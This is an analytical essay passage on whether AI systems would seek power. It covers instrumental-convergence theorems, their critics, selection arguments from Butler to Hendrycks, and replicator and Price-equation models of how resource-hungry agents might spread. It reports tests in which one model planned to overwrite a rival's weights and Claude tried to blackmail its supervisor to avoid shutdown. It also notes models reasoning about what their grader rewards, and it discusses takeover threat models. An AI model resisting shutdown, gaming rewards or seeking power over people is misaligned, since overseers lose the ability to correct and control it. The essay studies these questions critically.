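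Some experiments suggest that those habits limit what the reward can do. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could improve mathematical reasoning in certain language models even when the rewards were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correct answers. Retargetability requires that changing the reward changes the outcome, but those models still got better at mathematics after a very large change of reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied how often a model produced a target quotation before reinforcement learning began, and treated this starting frequency as determining whether the training succeeds. DQN had the same trouble in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it couldn't learn from rewards it never reached.

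According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the changes inside a model are also small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting, and adjusting those features directly recovers about 80% of the improvement. Other researchers disagree and hold that long enough training extends what a model can reason about. *Select and Improve* (2026) is compatible with both views. It finds that reinforcement learning selects among strategies already present in the earlier training data and can also improve them. The reward can change which strategies the model uses for which problems, but within a range that the earlier data helped to set. Training can also amplify or suppress traits that the reward doesn't target, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

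None of this looks like a uniform draw from compatible goals, and it is unclear how far language models acquire goals in Krakovna and Kramar's sense. OpenAI reported in 2026 that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. It also warned that such reasoning is a poor measure of whether a model seeks reward, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could come to pursue reward for its own sake, since language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning starts. Such a model would have a specific goal that its training favoured, so the n/(n+1) figure wouldn't apply to it.

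Users can also redirect a finished model by changing its prompt, so a capable model with access to tools may be highly retargetable this way even if reinforcement learning could only change its behaviour slightly. The theorem would then apply to most permutations of a request, which is a strange set to consider because people don't choose their requests by shuffling outcomes. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests however a user words them. Where that works, the model behaves like the stubborn Pac-Man, and no change of prompt will redirect it to the outcomes it refuses.

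## Do the theorems show that AI systems would seek dangerous amounts of power?

Even if training gives AI systems goals that money, computing power and continued operation would help them achieve, that wouldn't necessarily make them dangerous. Most people have such goals and aren't dangerous. To argue from the theorems to a catastrophe, someone also has to show that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity, and would accept the consequences of seeking it.

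### How much power is dangerous?

Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, to Goal Realization (resources would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them). The third claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. But the third claim goes much further than the second. Thorstad wants a monthly salary, and so pursues money to some degree. Hardly anyone seeks control of the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

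In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) note that almost anyone would take an easy $10 million, but many people would avoid becoming president of the United States, although the president controls far more. Someone who wants to play professional baseball, for example, would find the job a distraction. Great power brings duties and attention that a little money doesn't, so an argument that an agent wants some power doesn't by itself show that it wants a great deal.

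### Which claim do the theorems support?

Thorstad's first challenge is "premise shifting", which means proving one claim and then relying on another. The best-known theorem is about avoiding shutdown. This behaviour would matter a great deal if an AI system were already trying to take over, because people could not count on switching it off, but the theorem doesn't show why the system would try to take over. A program that avoids shutdown so that it can go on translating contracts has no obvious need to seek power over people.

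A defender could argue that an agent that prefers having more options will take all the resources it can, both to gain options and to stop people from taking them away. Thorstad answers that this preference may be far too weak to give the agent reason to cause a catastrophe. Seeking POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, doesn't imply a catastrophe either. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve the goals it might have, so even an agent that wants to save the whales can seek it. Whether people suffer depends on what the agent's goal is and what it takes to satisfy it.

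Levinstein and Rushing distinguish controlling resources that matter to people from being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens. They expect capable agents with distant goals to seek to be well placed in this sense, as a chess player takes the centre of the board before knowing how the game will end. Whether this requires controlling resources that matter to people depends on the agent's goal and abilities. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

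An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), does include resources. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) goes through the simplest case, in which each region is a collection of bits and the agent wants 1s. The agent can permanently spoil a 1 to get a unit of energy, then use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Suppose each 1 has a value of 1 to the agent in the region where people live, and a value of 3 in another region. The agent loses 1 and gains 3 each time it spoils a 1 in the people's region and uses the energy in the other, so it keeps doing this as long as the other region has 0s to change.

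If the two values are reversed, the resources flow towards the people. Thorstad objects that designers could choose a high value for the human region, and that the model gives no reason to expect a low one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this by arguing that an agent that cares a lot about a region will rearrange it heavily, and the result may not suit the people who live there. But this assumes that the agent's preferences differ from the people's, which the theorems don't prove.

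### Counting sheep

Thorstad's second challenge is "threat durability". A danger isn't much of a threat if developers could easily remove it, and a small change to the eight-state world seems to remove this one. The change replaces Off with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can stay in its current state or move to any other. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting a particular number of sheep.

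```
                 Dreamland
       (10 states, all linked, no exit)
                     ^
                     |
   left room  <--  start  -->  right room
     (a, b)                      (c, d)
```

Even with only three states, Dreamland contains a copy of each room. Turner and colleagues' result then implies that entering it is at least as good as entering either room for most reward functions, at every discount rate. Three states wouldn't be enough for most agents to choose Dreamland, because the two rooms together contain four states that could hold the reward, but ten are more than enough. The table counts the reward functions that give 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

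| Best first move | Original world with Off | Ten dream states, each a separate place | Ten dream states that always pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reasoning that made agents avoid the off switch now makes them put themselves to sleep. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders. If they accept the result, developers can deal with the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are much alike, the last column applies, and staying awake is favoured again. But they are then no longer giving every permutation equal weight, as the argument about Off required.

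Dreamland isn't convincing as a safety measure. The real world offers far more than four places to go, and any computer running Dreamland is part of the world, so a fine enough description of the world has at least as many states as Dreamland does. But Dreamland does work as a criticism of the count. The same environment gives ten to four for sleeping or four to one against it, depending on which differences the theorist counts, and the theorems don't determine which description fits a real agent.

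### Goals the agent doesn't have

Thorstad's third challenge concerns the relevance of permuted goals to an agent's behaviour. In the original eight-state world, an agent might value Off at 3, a and b at 2 each, c and d at 1 each, and the other three states at 0. This agent will switch itself off. It would go right if the values of Off and d were swapped, and left if the values of Off and a were swapped.

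These eight numbers can be assigned to the states in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, staying on is best under 1,210 of them, Off is best under 321, and the other 149 are ties. The agent in question has one set of values and acts on it, so the other assignments don't affect what it does. Thorstad calls the permutations "motivationally inert".

The other assignments of value could still matter to an observer if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad tests this idea with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the values describes someone who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks helping is terrible. Thorstad doesn't believe that different parents or genes could easily have led to those preferences. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share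 of permutations that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

This is a good reason not to read a share of permutations as a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. People who worry about AI doubt that training instils values as reliably as Thorstad's upbringing did. Thorstad offers some evidence that it might. The language model GPT-4o was told to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. But Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it, and a good answer in conversation is better evidence of understanding than of motivation.

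In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to tests with worse results. In one, a model planned to overwrite a competing model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with its own. In another, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These results weaken the reassurance because they show that models don't always act on the moral judgements they can produce. They don't support the permutation count, and in neither case did the model try to disempower humanity.

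### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random, which Thorstad disputes. Gallow calls the agent Sia and asks what an observer could then predict about its choices. An action counts as favoured if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. This is a low bar, because a favoured action can still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

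In Gallow's model, knowing how much Sia values one possible course of history doesn't help an observer predict how much it values another. Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that keep its present desires intact, and actions that allow more choices later.

The first bias comes from averaging. When an action could have many results, its expected value is an average in which the extremes partly cancel. It is therefore less often the best or the worst option than an action with one certain result, which Sia may love or hate. The effect can be modest. In one illustration with three actions, the chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that when Sia may care about the actions themselves as well as their results, each action has at least a 25% chance if there are three, and at least 12.5% if there are four.

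*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the bias towards keeping desires. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has.

The bias towards later choices is the closest to the theorems. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If its desires are random and it cares only about the prize, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it lets the first day pass with 90% probability. The purchasing program kept its cash for the same reason.

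Yet a preference for having more choices later can lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make Sia more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. It is also unclear whether eliminating people would give Sia more choices. Other thinking agents force decisions on it, so it might face fewer without them. Any plan to eliminate people would also leave a lot to chance, because it depends on how they respond.

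Gallow reports no bias towards acquiring resources, but this finding needs a qualification. A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, thought that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that plans which start by gaining power may be more numerous but may also leave more to chance, and that it is hard to say which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that any two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other while nearly all the best plans begin with the same step, such as improving technology. In the example of the ten prizes, each plan is equally likely to beat any other, but nine of the ten begin by waiting. The reader also suggested a fully predictable world in which better technology makes each action more effective without adding new actions, so that neither of Gallow's two biases would apply. Rationality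 alone therefore creates no general bias towards resources, but an environment in which money buys more choices or more control later still could.

Other readers of the draft objected that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly, but Gallow's random draw rules this out. Dreamland's sheep raise the same problem.

### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney offers the best defence of the thesis, written partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 criticisms. Tarsney takes an agent's power to depend on how freely it can set the chances of different outcomes. A position that offers everything another does, and more, is never worse for an agent that maximises expected utility. If the position lets the agent shift the chances of outcomes further in every direction, every such agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers it and would accept a small risk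 to reach it.

This result doesn't involve voting among permutations, so the sheep and old lady examples don't affect it. Tarsney suggests that, with a good deal of idealisation, extra money, energy or computing power could widen an agent's range in this way. But real choices almost always rule out some outcomes. An agent that has robbed a bank to get money can no longer bring about a history in which it never robbed the bank, and some agents care about that.

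Once a choice involves such trade-offs, there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses a choice with four possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't say which kind of agent is more common, so no measure of power can both rank these options and predict the choice.

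Tarsney argues that this matters less for an agent close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The agent may still not seek it if doing so has serious downsides or if the agent is already doing well.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an agent and a failed one is worth 0. The agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than the value it expects from leaving people in charge. If that value is 0.9, it needs a better than 90% chance, but if the value is 0.1, it needs only a little over 10%. A useful prediction therefore requires some idea of what the agent can do and how well its goals would fare without a takeover. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may predict relatively little if many parties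 hold comparable power, as people and states do today.

Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect the more worrying combination. In reply to a critic who noted that states seek power without destroying one another, they argue that deterrence needs opponents of roughly comparable strength, and that people might not be strong enough to deter a superintelligent system. They add that AI systems may live under hostile conditions, in which people keep replacing them, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. Such conditions correspond to a low u in the arithmetic above.

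They also concede that the force of the convergence argument is still under investigation, and need it only to lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but neither the theorems nor Tarsney's own results establish that the chance is 50%.

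In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to answer Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. If an agent regards its goal as settled but people can override that goal, the agent can expect to achieve less of it. Other things being equal, the agent therefore gains by making an override less likely. Even an agent that values human welfare could do this, because preventing an override need not hurt anyone. Clark grants that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes, since that agent has a reason to preserve their ability to override its goal.

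### The objections that remain

Six objections survive these replies:

1. A thing can help with a goal and still not be worth getting. To predict that an agent will pursue resources, one also needs to know its other values and the costs and risks it faces.
2. An agent can want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Tarsney's argument narrows this gap mainly for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power and poor prospects without it.
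3. Having more options isn't the same as controlling resources, and one agent's gain needn't be another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any.
4. The count of goals depends on how the theorist divides the world into states, as Dreamland shows.
5. The share of possible goals that favour an action isn't the probability that a trained system will take it. That probability depends on which goals training tends to produce.
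6. Many choices trade one kind of power for another, and no general measure of power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do in all of them.

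## How did the selection argument develop?

The selection argument is more than a century older than the power-seeking theorems, and people have used it to reach different conclusions. In some versions, whatever spreads fastest ends up holding most of the resources. In others, competition gradually eliminates activities and principles that people care about, because keeping them is a competitive disadvantage.

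### Machines that people breed

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and proposed that "subservience to the use of man" did for them what natural selection does for plants and animals. People keep making the machines that serve them well and stop making the others. Watches, for example, had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thought they might one day drive clocks to extinction.

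In Butler's argument, the trait that spreads among machines is usefulness to people. Butler imagined machines without avarice or ambition, which would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on people for fuel, repairs and reproduction. Butler still expected machines to gain supremacy, because every day more people were spending their lives tending them. Butler recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, but the argument is about expansion and doesn't require the machines to want anything.

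### A race with nobody in charge

Unlike Butler, the economist Robin Hanson explained why competition would favour spending resources on further growth. His paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) was about interstellar colonisation, not AI. In Hanson's model, ships called seeds fly to stars and found colonies, which grow until they launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony decides for itself how to behave.

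At the frontier, where nearly every star is still empty, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources a colony has left for seeds after building a launch site, C is the resources needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Suppose G is 1.1 for the leading colonies, meaning each founds an average of 1.1 new ones. Some colonists could launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, or fly a little further, losing more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This can continue until G falls to 1, when any colonists who went faster would eventually die out. If one seed in a million survives, each leading colony then launches a million seeds and founds one new colony.

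Colonists who spend some of their resources on living well fall behind even if nobody attacks them, and others reach the empty stars first. But in two cases, Hanson found that the winning strategy was for colonists to wait until growth at their star slowed before launching anything.

Selection in this model acts on colonisation strategies and favours the highest speed that a line of colonies can sustain, so the conclusion is about how colonists expand. It applies to their values indirectly, because the colonists at the frontier will be those whose preferences lead them to this strategy. This selection requires many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas long-range flights would involve few generations and might lead to different strategies. The model also assumes that colonies don't coordinate. Hanson made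 this condition explicit in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where he wrote that whether our descendants strip their environment or conserve it depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### What competition could remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what uncoordinated competition would do to the things that make life worth living. In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers, and the copies save money by outsourcing mental abilities such as arithmetic and language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Copies that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone to compete.

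Bostrom thinks people can afford such things today partly because human behaviour hasn't adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Human children also take years to grow up, which has helped the economy grow faster than the population. Software could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of digital minds might double within days and drive average income down towards subsistence.

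Agents that keep up the valued activities could lose by running out of resources and dying out, or by keeping everything they have while their share of the total shrinks. For example, a group whose wealth grows by 9% a year would be about 5,500 times richer after a century, but if it started level with a rival growing by 10%, its share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to 29%. Bostrom calls even this outcome a disaster, because the faster group uses up matter and energy that could have served better purposes. The slower group might disagree, since it would be far richer than before, provided that its rival left it alone. Bostrom doubts that the rival would do so indefinitely.

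Bostrom doesn't think anyone could prevent ruthless competitors from arising, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as possible. A society could instead tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidise the ways of life it wants to keep. But if one country did this alone, it would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code.

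In Bostrom's version, values drift as competition selects minds and ways of organising them for efficiency and fast copying, and whatever people care about disappears if it gets in the way. Bostrom claims only that past progress gives no good reason to rule this out.

### Patterns that seek influence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training tries a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies may seek influence, in the broad sense of power over what happens. They would tend to score well, because performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. Developers could try to favour systems that seem harmless, but then seeming harmless becomes the best way to obtain influence.

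Christiano used a form of the optimality argument to explain why training would find such policies at all. Many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. Selection then explains why influence-seeking policies persist and spread once they exist. Christiano didn't know how often they would appear, and gave a reason they might not: training changes policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

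Christiano's concern extends to whole economies, in which companies or bureaucracies can also be influence-seeking patterns. Such patterns would at first gain influence by being useful, but might stop cooperating once society depended so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many failed together. That conclusion is about expansion, while the first half of the essay describes how values drift. Trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure, so a police force might reduce reported crime without preventing any.

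Two years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifted attention from individual systems to the competition among them. "Multipolar" means that several parties hold power. In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need less and less from people. They flood the market with cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

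Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. Critch therefore attributes the outcome to a process that doesn't depend on who carries out which step, much as a group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front. Competition favours fast production, and waiting for people slows it down. The same pressure applies to governments, since countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose significance. Bostrom makes this point about a country that acts alone.

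The stories involve both expansion and a drift in values, and the drift needs more explanation. Competition may force a company to invest as much as its rivals, but it doesn't make the company value production for its own sake. A company that served its owners faithfully could invest just as heavily and hand them the proceeds later. The story ends badly only if the owners lose control. They might, for example, stop reviewing an automated chief executive's decisions because the reviews slow the company down.

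### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks put the argument in the form of Lewontin's conditions. He argued that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the premise about AI development, Hendrycks argues that there will be many AI systems, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. Hendrycks also expects new systems to inherit much from old ones, and the most successful to spread furthest, whether they are useful or only appear to be. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI could evolve much faster than animals, because software could go through several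 generations in a few minutes. The premise would fail if one trustworthy developer supplied nearly all advanced AI, but Hendrycks considers this very unlikely.

The premise about selfishness draws on biology. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing them spread faster than genes for caring for every cub. Hendrycks expects AI systems with weaker side-constraints (limits on how they may pursue their goals) to have a similar advantage. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and nobody would notice. Even if it seldom does, Hendrycks expects it to outperform the first in general.

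The theorems about having more options rest on similar reasoning, but here it applies to competing systems. It assumes that the AI can tell when it will get away with a crime, and that nobody treats it differently for being willing to commit one. Customers might pay more for an agent that can't cheat them, and banks might refuse to deal with one that can, so a strict rule against crime could help a system spread if outsiders could verify it. Hendrycks's claim is most convincing where outsiders can't verify such a rule.

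"Selfish" also covers more than it seems to, because it refers to a behaviour's effect on propagation. A program that puts a clerk out of work will often count as selfish, even if it never deceives anyone. It is easier to accept that selection favours AI of this kind than that it favours AI that lies and seizes power. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, similarly objects that Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum for natural selection and cover many different kinds of it.

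Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it could protect people from AI. One is reciprocity, in which helping others benefits the helper because those who were helped, or those who hear about it, will help in return. This works among people because even selfish people need others to get things done. AI systems might eventually stop needing people, who would then have little to offer in exchange.

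Another mechanism is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same gene. In the usual formula, selection favours helping if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Two identical copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Relatedness between a program and a person is about 0, so selection would not favour even a small sacrifice by the program, however much the person benefited. Kin selection could therefore make AI systems cooperate with one another without making them any kinder to people.

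Hendrycks proposes giving AI agents better intrinsic motivations, constraining what they can do, inspecting their internal workings, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Better training objectives alone wouldn't be enough, because they can't select against every kind of deception. It also follows from Hendrycks's argument that if constraints make a system less competitive, a careful developer will lose ground to careless ones unless the constraints apply to everybody. Hendrycks therefore also considers regulation and an "AI Leviathan", named after the sovereign who keeps the peace in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy.

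Hendrycks concludes that selection acts on AI systems and their designs, favours whatever helps them spread, and leaves control of the future to systems with little interest in what people value.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the journal *PNAS* published a version of the selection argument by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon produce AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They point to automated searches for better prompts and models, and to agents that reward or deploy themselves.

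The paper's main addition is to distinguish two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Butler's machines were in a breeder setting, since people chose which ones to build, whereas Hanson's colonists were closer to an ecosystem.

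Breeding has made farm animals easier to control, but Müller and colleagues don't expect selection to do the same for AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their reasoning. Breeders have selected animals for traits that don't help them escape human control, such as a cow's milk yield, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape it.

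The paper argues that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence, so evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human abilities. The trait that spreads is the ability to replicate. Because AI systems and people use some of the same resources, a system that copies itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, unless something else stopped the copying first.

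Müller and colleagues want people to restrict replication, track variants of models as if they were genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they don't favour deception. They also want humans to have complete central control over AI reproduction, because imperfect control favours the variants that can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The comparison shows which variants selection would favour, but not how fast they would spread. Bacteria were already numerous and dividing fast before anyone used antibiotics, and people disagree about how soon AI could be in a similar position. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is, which they deny in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

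## How can selection produce resource acquisition that nobody intends?

How soon evolving AI could become dangerous depends partly on how fast a type of AI spreads. That depends on the type's starting share, its growth advantage, and how reliably its traits persist.

### A small lead that compounds

In the market of 1,000 translation agents, suppose the ten that reinvest more start with 1% of the computing power. Their holdings grow by 10% a month and everyone else's by 5%. Call the two types fast and slow. After t months:

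fast holdings / slow holdings = (1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^t

The fast type holds half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, so (1.10/1.05)^t has to equal 99. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) = 4.595/0.0465, or about 99 months. (It is a coincidence that the answer matches the 99 in the formula.)

| Month | Fast type's share of computing power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
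| 150 | 92% |
| 200 | 99% |

The slow agents grow too, and by month 99 they have about 125 times the computing power they started with. The fast type would have reached half in about 47 months if it had started with 10% instead of 1%, or in about 51 months if it had grown at 15% instead of 10%.

The replicator equation extends this to any number of types:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share held by type i, fᵢ is its fitness (in this example, its growth rate), and f̄ is the average fitness of all types, weighted by their shares. The left side is the rate at which pᵢ changes. A type gains share as long as it grows faster than average. A type with no share stays at zero, so selection can only spread traits that already exist.

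For monthly steps, the equivalent rule is to multiply a type's share by its growth factor and divide by the average growth factor. In the first month, the average factor is 0.01 × 1.10 + 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0505, so the fast type's share rises from 1% to 1% × 1.10/1.0505, or 1.047%.

Goals don't appear anywhere in these formulas, so the agents' reasons for reinvesting make no difference unless they affect growth.

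### When the setting doesn't stick

So far, computing power that starts out fast has stayed fast. Suppose instead that owners reinstall some of their agents each month, which restores the ordinary setting. After each month's growth, a fraction m of the fast type's holdings therefore goes over to the slow type. The fast type now multiplies its holdings by 1.10 × (1 − m) each month, and it persists only if that is more than 1.05:

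m < 1 − 1.05/1.10, or about 4.5%

This limit is a fraction of everything the fast type holds. If reversion affected only newly bought computing power, the limit would be 50%, because losing half of its 10% growth would bring the fast type down to the slow type's 5%.

Below the limit, the fast type never takes over entirely, because some of its holdings keep reverting to the slow type. Its long-run share is 1 − 22m, which is 78% if 1% reverts each month, 56% if 2% does, and 12% if 4% does. Above the limit, its share shrinks towards zero, even though each fast agent outgrows the slow ones until someone reinstalls it. The biologist Steven Frank analyses this kind of balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011).

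To include imperfect heredity in the replicator equation, a modeller can add a table of transfers between types. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, uses a standard version, the replicator-mutator equation:

dpᵢ/dt = Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ Mⱼᵢ − pᵢ f̄

Mⱼᵢ is the fraction of type j's growth that ends up as type i. If all of each type's growth stays within that type, the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. When heredity is poor, the fitter type can remain the rarer one. In Farzulla's extreme case, 1% of all growth becomes type 1 and 99% becomes type 2, whichever type produced it. Type 1 then ends up with a 1% share, however fit it is.

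### Splitting the change in two

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect heredity:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

We can apply selection here by treating each unit of computing power as an individual. Its descendants next month are the unit itself and any new units its earnings buy.

- z is the unit's trait value: 1 if it runs under the fast setting and 0 if it runs under the slow one. The average, z̄, is then the fast type's share, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over the month.
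- w is the unit's fitness, meaning how many units descend from it: 1.10 for fast and 1.05 for slow. The average, w̄, is 1.0505.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if units with the trait leave more descendants. This is the selection part.
- E(w Δz) is the transmission part. Δz is the difference between a unit's trait and the average trait of its descendants, and E takes the average over all units.

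Price meant selection to cover inanimate objects too, so computing power can be treated as having descendants. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) points out that his equation needs only an earlier population, a later one, the trait value of every member, and a record of which earlier member each later member came from.

In the first month, Cov(w, z) = 0.01 × 1.10 − 1.0505 × 0.01 = 0.000495. Dividing by 1.0505 gives a gain of 0.047 percentage points, the same as before. If 2% of the fast type's holdings revert, the descendants of a fast unit have an average trait value of 0.98, so Δz is −0.02. E(w Δz) is then 0.01 × 1.10 × (−0.02) = −0.00022, so this reversion cancels almost half of the gain from selection. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

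| Fast holdings that revert each month | Selection | Transmission | Change in the first month | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.047 | 0 | +0.047 | 100% |
| 2% | +0.047 | −0.021 | +0.026 | 56% |
| 4.5% | +0.047 | −0.047 | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | +0.047 | −0.105 | −0.058 | 0% |

The selection column never changes, because the fast type always has the same growth advantage. Only the amount of that advantage that remains after transmission varies.

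The Price equation is an accounting identity. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by rearranging the definitions of the averages, so it holds exactly whatever happens. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) describes it as the chain rule for differences, applied to a population average. Frank answers critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. He agrees that it is a tautology in the mathematical sense, but thinks writing the same quantity in a different form can still be illuminating.

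The critics have a point about forecasting, though. The growth factors of 1.10 and 1.05 came from the example, and the Price equation can't predict when they will change. If the customers run out in month 30, both factors will change, and the equation will describe the new situation just as exactly, but only after the fact. Frank acknowledges that, without further assumptions, it contains too little information to follow a population through several rounds. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will accumulate resources has to explain why acquiring them would raise fitness and keep raising it. The same is true when researchers apply the equation to reinforcement learning.

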